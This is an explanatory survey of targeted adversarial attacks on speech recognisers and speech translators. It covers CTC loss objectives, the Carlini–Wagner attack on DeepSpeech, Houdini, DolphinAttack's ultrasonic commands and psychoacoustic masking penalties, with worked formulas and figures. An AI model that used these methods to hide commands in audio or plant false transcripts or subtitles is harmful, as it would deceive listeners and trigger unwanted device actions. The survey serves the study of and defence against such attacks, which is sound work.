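# Targeted adversarial attacks on speech recognition and speech translation

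## How speech systems work and what a targeted attack demands

A targeted adversarial attack on a speech system is a deliberate, usually slight change to a sound that makes the system output words the attacker chose, while a human listener hears ordinary speech, music or noise. These systems turn speech into text for dictation, voice assistants and subtitles, or translate it into another language. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made an open-source speech recogniser transcribe recordings as phrases unrelated to what the speaker said. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something similar to translation models in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. People worry that such attacks could cause a home assistant to unlock a door in response to a command hidden in a song, or a translated subtitle to attribute an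 insult to a speaker who never said it.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers. For DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, one second of sound is 16,000 samples, each a 16-bit integer that records the waveform's height at one instant. A single sample holds almost no information about words, so a recogniser first cuts the waveform into short frames and measures how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. Whisper, the OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. It reduces each frame to 80 numbers, the logarithms of the energy in 80 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which, roughly like human hearing, is finer at low pitches than at high ones. Whisper works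 on 30 seconds at a time, so 480,000 samples become 3,000 frames of 80 values.

Engineers design the feature extraction stage by hand. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), counts this among the main differences from image recognition, where a network usually takes in the raw pixels. An attacker's change to the waveform has an effect only if it shows up in the features.

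A neural network then turns the features into probabilities over written symbols, and a decoding step turns the probabilities into text. Recognisers differ most in these two steps.

Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, dealt with a practical nuisance: training data usually pairs a recording with its transcript but does not mark when each letter occurs. A network trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for the space and for a special blank symbol ε. To read off the text, the decoder merges runs of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks. The frame sequence a a b ε ε b becomes "abb", and the blanks are what keep the two b's apart. A sequence with one symbol per frame is an alignment. Its probability is the product of the frame probabilities, and the probability of a text $t$ is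 the sum over all the alignments that reduce to it:

$$\Pr(t \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(t)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $\Pi(t)$ is the set of alignments of $t$, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to alignment $\pi$'s symbol at frame $i$.

Finding the most probable text exactly would take too long, so decoders approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, while beam search keeps several candidate texts. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a clip has only two frames, and in each the network gives the blank (ε) a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing. But "a" has three alignments (aa, aε, εa) with a total probability of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for the empty text, so beam search can output "a". An attacker therefore has to know or guess which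 decoder the system uses.

A CTC model makes its prediction for each frame from the audio, without using the letters it predicts for other frames. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) call this the design's main weakness in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, because the model learns little about which letters tend to follow which and often needs a separate language model to help it spell.

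Whisper belongs to the other large family, the encoder-decoder models. Its encoder turns the features into a sequence of internal representations $h$. Its decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the probability of the next token is

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

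where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written and $c$ for a few prompt tokens. In Whisper the prompt tokens specify the language, whether to transcribe or to translate into English, and whether to add timestamps. The decoder appends a token and repeats the step until it produces an end marker.

Radford and colleagues describe such a decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. One consequence was that early Whisper models tended to insert plausible but nearly always wrong speaker names, because many training transcripts contained names that nobody could have inferred from the sound. Further training fixed this, but the error shows that such a model can produce text with little acoustic support. Because each token depends on those before it, changing a single token can alter everything after it.

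Both families are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a public comparison of recognisers that covered 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The open models include 32 with transformer decoders like Whisper's, 12 that use a large language model as the decoder, 26 with CTC and 8 with transducers, a design suited to live transcription (hybrids count twice). The most accurate open model, which has a transformer decoder, gets about 5.4% of words wrong on average in English. The most accurate CTC model gets 7.4% wrong but transcribes about five times as fast. Roughly a third of the open models build on Whisper's encoder, so a weakness there could affect many models besides OpenAI's own, if attacks carry over from one model to another.

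### Translation in two steps or one

The older way to translate speech is a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a text model translates the transcript. *MCAT* (2025) gives Whisper followed by the translation model NLLB as an example. An end-to-end system such as SeamlessM4T uses a single network to map speech to text in the other language without a transcript. A speech synthesiser can then read the translation aloud. Seamless models predict the output speech from features that the decoder produces while generating the translated text. Liu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can target the text even when the victim hears only speech.

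To attack a cascade, an attacker only needs to control the transcript, because the translator will treat a planted sentence like any other. An end-to-end system has no transcript to alter, so the attacker must control the target-language text directly. Even without an attack, mistakes in a cascade's transcript carry over into the translation, which developers call error propagation. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) attributes a poor result on one test set to this problem. A three-stage cascade scored 0.646 there on a standard measure of translation quality, while an end-to-end model scored 0.838.

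Cascades are still competitive. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 cascaded and direct systems with 6 speech LLMs, which are large language models with an audio encoder attached. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the newest speech LLMs matched or beat them in some settings. Calling a model "end-to-end" also doesn't tell us how it works internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found the speech LLM Ultravox almost indistinguishable in behaviour from a recogniser followed by the same language model, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. That study did not test attacks, but it gives a reason to doubt that all end-to-end models are the same kind of target.

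### The attack problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person notices nothing amiss. Write $f$ for the whole path from waveform to text, $x$ for the original recording and $t$ for the text the attacker wants. The task is to find a perturbation $\delta$, a second waveform added to the first, that solves

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{size}(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

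with $x+\delta$ staying inside the range of values that an audio file can hold. "Size" stands in for how noticeable the change is, and the choice of measure is a problem of its own.

An untargeted attack needs only $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. Carlini and Wagner dismiss that goal as mostly uninteresting for speech, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" achieves little. In a targeted attack, some targets are much easier to reach than others. For example, Abdullah and colleagues note that an attacker may get a recording of "lock" transcribed as "clock" more easily than as "open".

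Targeted attacks on image classifiers came first, and the method does not carry over directly to speech recognisers. An image classifier gives a probability to each label in a fixed list, so the attacker has to raise the probability of one label. A speech recogniser outputs a string of characters, and there are too many possible strings to list. Twenty-six letters and a space make about 200 trillion strings of ten characters, and each added character multiplies that number by 27.

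In a CTC model, the probability of the attacker's target text is spread over many alignments, and the attacker does not know in advance which alignment requires the smallest change to the recording. DeepSpeech produces 50 frames per second, and the four letters of "open" can be aligned to 50 frames in just over a billion ways. Dynamic programming can add up the probabilities of all these alignments without listing them, which is why the CTC training loss can also serve as an attack objective. Because each frame yields at most one character, no perturbation can make DeepSpeech write more than 50 characters for a second of sound.

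An attacker targeting an encoder-decoder model does not have to choose an alignment, but under greedy decoding each token of the target must score highest given the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues' own attack works on models of this type, so their claim that token-by-token prediction makes earlier attacks on recognisers ineffective is best read as applying to particular methods.

The condition $f(x+\delta)=t$ is hard to work with directly. As $\delta$ changes smoothly, the text stays the same and then jumps, so a failed attempt doesn't show how to change $\delta$ to get closer to $t$. These obstacles looked serious before 2018. Houdini, the best earlier method that Carlini and Wagner could point to, reached only phrases that sounded like the original. The attacker's one advantage is having 16,000 numbers to adjust for every second of audio.

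### What the attacker knows and how the sound arrives

How an attacker solves the problem depends on what they can find out about the recogniser. Abdullah and colleagues split a system into its task, preprocessing, feature extraction, network and decoder, and ask which of these the attacker knows and what the system returns when the attacker submits a sound. Four situations matter in practice.

| The attacker has | What this permits | Example |
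|---|---|---|
| The parameters | Exact gradients, which give the effect of every audio sample on every output probability | A model with published weights |
| Scores for the possible outputs | Estimates of those gradients from repeated queries | A recogniser that returns "lock" 90%, "look" 7%, "lokk" 3% |
| The final text only | Trial and error, with much less information per query | A commercial voice assistant |
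| Nothing | Only sounds prepared beforehand, without feedback | A surveillance system that transcribes phone calls |

The first row is the white-box setting. Papers differ in what they call the other settings. Taori and colleagues used "black box" in the title of a 2018 paper on an attack that needed the recogniser's probabilities, while Abdullah and colleagues classify the same attack as grey-box. The number of queries also matters, because services charge for them and many near-identical recordings may alert the operator.

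It is no longer far-fetched to assume that an attacker has full access to the target model. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues considered such white-box attacks impractical against real products, because companies keep their models secret. Since then, OpenAI has published Whisper's weights, in 2022, and 74 of the 86 systems on the leaderboard in March 2026 were open, though the leaderboard doesn't show which systems companies deploy.

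The route by which the audio reaches the model also matters. An attack delivered as an uncompressed file arrives with every sample intact. An over-the-air attack passes through a loudspeaker, a room with echoes and background noise, and a microphone, any of which may erase a delicate perturbation. Telephone lines and MP3 compression also remove detail. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, considers file-based attacks of limited practical value and notes that people can typically hear the ones that work over the air. He may underrate file-based attacks. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a video with an altered soundtrack to a platform that automatically subtitles it in other languages, so the audio doesn't need to be played over the air.

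### Measuring success and loudness

Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if the output matches the target exactly, with no misspelling and no extra character. The rule is clear and somewhat harsh: "unlock the doors" would fail where the target was "unlock the door", though a voice assistant might well act on it. Many studies therefore also report the word error rate, which compares an output with a reference text:

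$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "lock the door" and the output is "please open the back door now", the output has one substitution and three insertions, so the rate is 4/3, or 133%.

The meaning of an attack's error rate depends on which text serves as the reference. A high rate against the speaker's actual words shows that the attack disrupted the transcript, but not that it produced the attacker's sentence. To show that, the rate against the target text must be low. Formatting can distort either rate. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut Whisper's measured error rate by as much as half on some datasets, usually because of a quirk such as contractions split by a space.

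Loudness is harder to pin down. Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech. Their first version of the attack averaged −31 dB. Since $10^{-31/20} \approx 0.028$, the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 2.8% of the speech's. If the speech peaked at 20,000, the perturbation peaked at about 564. They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Individual examples varied widely, with 95% falling between −15 dB (18% of the speech peak) and −45 dB (about half a percent).

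Other papers report a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares energy over the whole clip:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A quieter perturbation gives a larger positive signal-to-noise ratio. Flipping the sign of a peak-based figure such as −31 dB does not give this ratio, because the ratio compares root-mean-square levels instead of peaks. For example, one second of speech might peak at 20,000 but have a root-mean-square level of only 2,000 because of its pauses and soft consonants. A perturbation of plus or minus 564 in every sample then gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 dB, while a single click of height 564 gives 53 dB. Both are −31 dB by peak level. Converting one figure into the other requires the waveforms, so a ranking of attacks that mixes the two is not valid.

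Neither measure is a good guide to what people hear. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the ear does not respond linearly, so a sound can be small by either measure and still be jarring. Listening tests assess this more directly, but the ones they reviewed did not account for all the factors that affect what people make out, including age, first language, audio equipment and room noise.

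## Computing a perturbation for a chosen transcript

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner became the first to change an ordinary recording slightly and make a speech recogniser transcribe it as an arbitrary sentence. They used the recogniser's training loss as the attacker's objective. Several groups had previously made recognisers accept commands that bystanders could not understand or could not hear.

### Attacks before 2018

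The first of these attacks exploited the fact that feature extraction discards information. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) computed the features of a spoken command at a deliberately coarse setting, then ran the calculation backwards to get a new waveform. The result was rough and noisy but kept enough of the features for a recogniser to identify the command. The title is a phrase that Google's assistant often mistook for "OK Google". More than 95% of listeners transcribed the clean "OK Google" perfectly, but for the rebuilt version, the median transcription contained as many phoneme errors as the phrase has phonemes. The method relied heavily on manual selection, with two of the researchers each listening to about 500 candidates to pick out the promising ones.

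In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with background noise. Phones recognised 60% of the mangled commands and people understood 41%. People understood the mangled version of "call 911" more often than the normal one (94% against 87%). The researchers' explanation was that they already knew the phrase when they chose the candidate, so they misjudged how hard it was to understand.

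Their second attack assumed full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an older type of open-source recogniser that models speech as a sequence of phoneme states. They built the sound from scratch, one short frame at a time, using gradient descent to find samples whose features matched the next state that Sphinx had to pass through. They also aimed for only four frames per phoneme, compared with about a dozen in human speech. Sphinx handles speech this fast much better than people do. It recognised one command, which took 32 hours to compute, in 82 of 100 plays through a loudspeaker half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of the attack commands had the right meaning.

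A listener who fails to transcribe a clip may still have heard more than noise. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that people struggle to report much of what they perceive, so direct questions can give a wrong estimate of how much human and machine hearing overlap. *Hidden Voice Commands* included a somewhat less direct test, which placed a mangled phrase between two spoken ones. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe the mangled phrase.

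Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made the command inaudible by moving it to ultrasound. Let $m(t)$ be the spoken command and $f_c$ a frequency above the range of human hearing. The attacker plays

$$s(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Microphones add a little of the squared signal to their output, which is roughly $As + Bs^2$ for an input $s$. The squared term contains $\tfrac{B}{2}(1+m)^2$, which does not oscillate at the ultrasonic frequency and expands to $Bm(t)$, a scaled copy of the command, plus some distortion. The device then filters out the ultrasound, leaving the command. If the microphone were perfectly linear, its output would be only ultrasound, and the filter would remove it.

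Zhang and colleagues tested 7 recognisers on 16 device models and found that each of their attacks worked on at least one recogniser. The maximum range varied from 2 centimetres to 1.75 metres. The recogniser transcribes correctly in this attack, because the signal that reaches it contains a spoken command. A more robust neural network would therefore not help much, and the researchers proposed changing the microphones or detecting the distortion that the attack leaves behind.

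All three papers describe ways to make a new sound. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, altered existing recordings instead. They wanted to attack the word error rate itself, but an error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Their substitute multiplies it by a smooth factor:

$$\Pr_{\gamma \sim N(0,1)}\big[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\big] \cdot \mathrm{WER}(\hat{y}, y)$$

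Here $g$ is the model's score for a text, $y$ is the correct text and $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction. The first factor approaches 1 as the prediction's score rises further above the correct text's score. It varies smoothly with the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient. For a targeted attack, $y$ is instead the attacker's chosen text.

This worked well as an untargeted attack. At the smallest perturbation the researchers tried, the word error rate was 2.3 times as high as with the ordinary CTC loss. In a listening test, people could tell altered recordings from originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Targeted attacks were less successful. When the target sounded very different from the speech, the output was wrong but did not resemble the target. Even a similar-sounding target produced only an approximation. The researchers aimed for "a green thank saint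 frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", which is a failure under Carlini and Wagner's rule that only an exact match counts.

### The CTC loss as an attack objective

Cisse and colleagues regarded the CTC loss as a weak stand-in for the error rate. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless built their attack on it. The loss is the negative logarithm of a text's total probability over its alignments:

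$$\ell(x, t) = -\log \Pr(t \mid x)$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain of the transcript $t$ and grows as $t$ becomes less probable. In training, engineers adjust the network to reduce this loss on fixed recordings and their transcripts. The attacker instead keeps the network fixed, replaces the true transcript with the desired text, and adjusts the recording to reduce the loss. Because the loss changes smoothly with the audio, unlike the model's output transcript, the attacker can use it to work out how to change the recording even after a failed attempt.

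Carlini and Wagner first considered minimising the loudness of the perturbation plus a multiple of this loss. The trouble is that they measure loudness by the highest peak. The gradient of a maximum involves only the sample that is currently the loudest, so an optimiser can press one peak down while another rises, and it may never settle. They therefore minimised the energy of the perturbation, to which every sample contributes, and turned the peak level into a cap:

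$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight given to matching the target text relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser leaves the recording almost unchanged. If it is too large, the optimiser produces a louder perturbation than the attack needs. The attacker starts with a cap $\tau$ high enough to make a solution easy to find, then lowers it after each success until the optimiser can no longer find one.

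Each step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample. The chain rule gives this gradient by working back from the loss through the network's outputs and the features to the samples. Earlier researchers had found feature extraction the difficult part. It consists of a Fourier transform, sums over frequency bands, a logarithm and a further linear transform, all of which have derivatives. *Hidden Voice Commands* differentiated through it one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner optimised the whole clip at once, which lets a change in one place compensate for a change elsewhere. They allowed up to 5,000 steps per example.

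The large number of steps seems to matter. A single gradient step can fool an image classifier. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on speech, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off far above what the target required. A single step could garble a transcript but not produce a chosen one. They attributed this to the feature extraction and the network's many recurrent steps, which together make the output a highly nonlinear function of the input.

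### A worked example with two frames

Take a clip of only two frames and a model that knows two letters and the blank symbol ε. In frame 1 the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "b" 0.1 and the blank 0.3. In frame 2 it gives "a" 0.2, "b" 0.5 and the blank 0.3. The attacker wants the output "b". Suppose that a perturbation changes frame 1 to "a" 0.2, "b" 0.5 and blank 0.3, and leaves frame 2 as it was. Five texts are possible:

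| Text | Alignments | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | aa, aε, εa | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| "ab" | ab | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "b" | bb, bε, εb | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| "ba" | ba | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| (empty) | εε | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Before the attack, the three alignments of "b" have probabilities of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which add up to 0.23. The loss is −log 0.23 ≈ 1.47. After the attack, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60. "b" is now the most probable text. Greedy decoding also outputs "b", because it is the most probable symbol in both frames and the decoder merges the repeat.

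The attack can succeed before the loss reaches zero. In this example, a loss of 0.60 is enough. For a real clip, the loss can be much higher, because a huge number of other strings share the remaining probability. In one attack that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcript became correct only when the loss fell below 10. If that loss is a natural logarithm for the whole clip, 10 corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%, which was evidently still higher than the probability of any other transcript.

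### Fixing the alignment

With the CTC loss, the optimiser also keeps working on characters that are already transcribed correctly. In the example, it would go on raising the probability of "b" above 0.55. Carlini and Wagner give the case of a clip transcribed as "ABCX" when the target is "ABCD". Only the last letter has to change, but making the "A" more like an "A" also lowers the CTC loss. Each such improvement adds perturbation that the attack doesn't need.

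Their second stage therefore uses a margin loss, which stops rewarding progress in a frame once the right symbol is in the lead. If $\pi_i$ is the symbol wanted in frame $i$ and $y^i_s$ is the model's output for symbol $s$ there, the loss for that frame is

$$L_i = \max\Big(\max_{s \neq \pi_i} y^i_s - y^i_{\pi_i},\; 0\Big)$$

(The published formula has the two terms the other way round, which would penalise success. The order here matches the explanation that goes with it.) The new objective adds up the frames:

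$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i L_i \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

Each frame now has its own constant $c_i$ because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant would have to be large enough for the hardest character, making the perturbation louder than necessary everywhere else.

A margin loss requires a target symbol for each frame, so the attacker must commit to one of the many alignments. Carlini and Wagner finish the first stage and use the most likely symbol in each frame of its result. The second stage starts from the first stage's perturbation and makes it quieter. In the two-frame example, the first stage ended with "b" leading in both frames, so the second would aim for bb. This alignment is a reasonable guess, but it may not require the smallest perturbation. In the original clip, "b" trailed "a" by 0.5 in frame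 1 while the blank trailed it by only 0.3, so aiming for εb might have taken a smaller change.

The second stage can produce examples that work with greedy decoding but fail with beam search, as the same numbers show. Suppose the attacker had wanted "ab" and had fixed the alignment ab. In the original clip, "a" is the most probable symbol in frame 1 and "b" in frame 2, so the margin loss is already zero and the optimiser only reduces the perturbation. Greedy decoding returns "ab". But "a" has three alignments with a total probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for "ab", so a beam search that adds up alignments can return "a". The CTC loss for "ab" is still 1.20 at this point, so minimising it would have further raised the probability of "ab". This is why Carlini and Wagner guarantee the quieter examples only for greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target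 than to the original phrase without matching the target exactly.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech. They took the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and chose 10 wrong transcripts at random for each. The only other condition was that the clip had enough frames to hold the target. The first stage succeeded for all 1,000 pairs. They then tried harder variants:

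| Attack | Mean peak level relative to the original | Perturbation's peak as a share of the original's |
|---|---|---|
| CTC loss only | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| With the second stage (greedy decoding) | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Target of 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Music as the original sound | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence as the target | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. That figure makes sense as a comparison of energy, since 0.028 squared is about 0.0008, but it makes the change sound smaller than saying that its peak amplitude is nearly 3% of the original's. They published recordings for readers to judge and did not report a listening test.

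At DeepSpeech's maximum of 50 characters per second, the only possible alignment has a new character in every frame, so the attacker can use the margin loss from the start. A doubled letter would not fit because it needs a blank in between. For the music attack, Carlini and Wagner used five-second classical clips without speech and needed 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. The attack therefore works without a human voice in the original audio, although starting from one makes the perturbation quieter on average.

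Hiding speech was the easiest task because the attacker only has to make either the blank or the space the leading symbol in each frame. In the main experiment, each extra character in the target raised the distortion by about 0.1 dB, but longer original recordings were easier to attack than shorter ones. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the ease of hiding speech. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can suppress those that don't fit and keep a sequence that already resembles the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create characters that have no similar sounds in the audio.

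These results showed that such perturbations exist for one recogniser whose parameters the attacker knows. They did not show whether a perturbation would transfer to another model or whether one perturbation could work on many recordings. Attacks on encoder-decoder models need a different, token-by-token objective. Computing one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, though running ten at once cut this to a few minutes each.

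None of the examples still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Even random noise too weak to affect the transcript of a normal recording could remove the target transcript. Carlini and Wagner could make an example withstand a given level of such noise, but only by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder.

### Faster and quieter perturbations

In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) tracked how many single-character edits separated the current transcript from the target during optimisation. The last three edits took 55% of the optimisation time, and the last one alone took 32%. By then only a few stretches of the audio still produce wrong characters, but the optimiser keeps adjusting all of it.

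They find those stretches and give them more weight. At any point in the attack, the method can compare the current transcript with the target, trace each wrong character back to the frames that produced it and multiply the perturbation there by 1.2. After the first success, it gradually shortens the optimiser's steps to avoid overshooting a quieter solution. Carlini and Wagner's per-frame constants serve a similar purpose, but are applied only after the first stage has produced a working example. Liu, Wan and colleagues also recompute the alignment during the attack and keep the CTC loss, which counts all alignments. Their examples also work against beam search.

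They also restricted the attack to 75% of the audio samples and added a penalty to the objective for abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples, which people tend to hear as harsh clicks. This penalty gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of 31.9 dB, compared with 30.2 dB when they penalised only the energy of the perturbation. They say the improvement is easier to hear than one would expect from the numbers, but they too offer recordings and no listening test.

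On the first 100 Common Voice test clips, the attack succeeded every time and took 251 seconds per example. The perturbation's peak averaged −46.9 dB relative to the original's, or about 0.45% of it. Liu, Wan and colleagues compare this with −38 dB and roughly 3,600 seconds for Carlini and Wagner. The reduction in loudness is substantial, especially as the −38 dB examples were reliable only against greedy decoding.

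The gain in speed is harder to assess. The comparison figures match those in the 2018 paper, so they probably do not come from a new run. The older attack took an hour to compute one example alone, but when it computed ten in parallel, it also needed only minutes for each. Much of the saving seems to come from stopping earlier, since the new attack runs for at most 500 steps and the old one for up to 5,000.

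Altering fewer audio samples also made the adversarial examples more robust to noise. Liu, Wan and colleagues added a random value between −5 and 5 to every sample, a tiny amount on a scale that runs to 32,768 if they used the usual 16-bit values. After this, 23% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack still produced the target text, compared with 42% of those made by altering 75% of the samples and 71% of those made by altering 5%. With noise of up to ±30, the figures were 1%, 6% and 27%.

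Their explanation is that an example made up mostly of original samples behaves more like an ordinary recording. Another possible reason is that an attack confined to a few samples has to change each of them more, and weak noise cannot easily cancel a large change. The second explanation would fit their finding that altering too few samples lowers both the signal-to-noise ratio and the success rate. The test covered only artificial noise added to a file, and an echoing room changes a sound far more.

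## Keeping the perturbation inaudible and making it survive playback

People could hear the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner computed in 2018, and the perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Carlini and Wagner expected later work to solve the second problem, as researchers already had for images. Over the next two years, several groups worked on one or both problems. The two goals turned out to conflict, because the acoustics of a room destroy a quieter perturbation more easily.

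### Why an amplitude cap is a poor model of hearing

How audible a perturbation is depends on its pitch and on what other sounds are playing at that moment, but a cap on its peak is the same regardless of either. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula for the faintest tone that people can hear in silence, which gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. People can therefore hear the higher tone at about a twenty-fifth of the amplitude required for the lower one, so no single cap suits both.

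A loud sound can make quieter sounds near it in frequency inaudible, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 encoders calculate which details will be masked so they can discard them. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where in a recording a perturbation would be inaudible.

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, found that a perturbation with more energy can leave the audio with better estimated sound quality. They made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 clips as "open the door", first with only a limit on the perturbation's energy and then with an added penalty that was lower wherever the speech masks more. The penalty reduced the average signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the perturbation had more than twice as much energy, but the estimated sound quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. Without the penalty, the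 optimiser had spread the perturbation across all frequencies, including those where the speech did not mask it. Szurley and Kolter did not test the clips on listeners. The quality scores came from PESQ, a program that is itself a model of hearing, so the result shows only that its estimates are consistent with the masking model used in the penalty.

### Computing a masking threshold

The calculation starts with the energy at each frequency in short, overlapping windows, as a recogniser's feature extraction does. This gives a grid with one cell for each time and frequency. Qin and colleagues use windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds of their recordings) and start a new one every 32 milliseconds. They then shift the levels so that the loudest frequency in each window is at 96 dB. The attacker has to assume a level because they can't know how loud the listener will set the volume.

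Next come the maskers, the sounds strong enough to hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold in silence, and be the strongest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match how the ear groups frequencies. A masker with level $P$ at position $b$ on this scale hides sounds at position $b'$ up to the level

$$T = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + S$$

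The term $S$ describes how masking fades with distance. Below the masker's frequency, it falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above it, the fall is only $27 - 0.37\,(P-40)$ dB per Bark for a masker louder than 40 dB, so loud sounds mask much further upwards than downwards. The overall threshold $\theta$ in a cell adds up the power of the contributions from all maskers and from the threshold in silence, $A$:

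$$\theta = 10\log_{10}\Big(10^{A/10} + \sum_j 10^{T_j/10}\Big)$$

For example, a single masker of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz lies at 8.5 on the Bark scale. In a cell one Bark higher, at about 1,170 Hz, the masking falls by 27 − 0.37 × 40 = 12.2 dB, so the masker hides anything up to 80 − 6.0 − 2.3 − 12.2 ≈ 59.4 dB. The threshold in silence is about 3 dB there and adds almost nothing. One Bark below the masker, at about 850 Hz, the threshold is 44.6 dB. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, although noisy sounds mask more strongly, so their threshold is conservative.

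### Two ways to use the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, use the threshold to control how fast the perturbation may grow in each cell. Their target was Kaldi, an open-source toolkit whose neural network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds, after which a search finds the most likely words. They took the hearing thresholds $H$ from the MP3 model. If $D$ is the level of the perturbation in a cell, measured on the same scale, the remaining headroom is

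$$\Phi^* = \max(H - D + \lambda,\; 0)$$

where $\lambda$ is a tolerance in decibels. At each step, the attack multiplies the gradient for the cell by two factors:

$$\nabla X^* = \nabla X \cdot \hat{\Phi} \cdot \hat{H}$$

The hats mean that the headroom and the threshold are rescaled to range from 0 to 1 over the whole clip. The optimiser takes large steps in cells where the audio masks the perturbation well, and small steps or none elsewhere.

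Qin and colleagues instead add a penalty to the attacker's objective for energy above the threshold:

$$\ell(x,\delta,t) = \ell_{\text{net}}(x+\delta,\,t) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(\bar{p}_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big)$$

The first term measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target text $t$. In the second, $\bar{p}_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ and $K$ is the number of frequencies in the window. The weight $\alpha$ rises while the attack succeeds and falls while it fails.

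If the perturbation reaches 65 dB in the cell at 1,170 Hz, and the threshold there is 59.4 dB in both hearing models, the cell adds 5.6 to the sum in Qin and colleagues' formula. This pushes the optimiser to make the perturbation quieter there. At 55 dB, the perturbation would be below the threshold and the cell would add nothing.

In Schönherr and colleagues' method with $\lambda = 0$, the cell's headroom is −5.6 dB, which the formula sets to zero. The cell's gradient is then also zero, so the perturbation there stops growing but stays 5.6 dB above the threshold. With $\lambda = 20$, the headroom is 14.4 dB. If headroom in the clip ranges from 0 to 72 dB, the first factor is 14.4/72 = 0.2. If the cell's threshold lies three quarters of the way from the clip's lowest threshold to its highest, the second factor is 0.75. The optimiser then uses 0.2 × 0.75 = 15% of the original gradient and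 can push the perturbation even further above the threshold.

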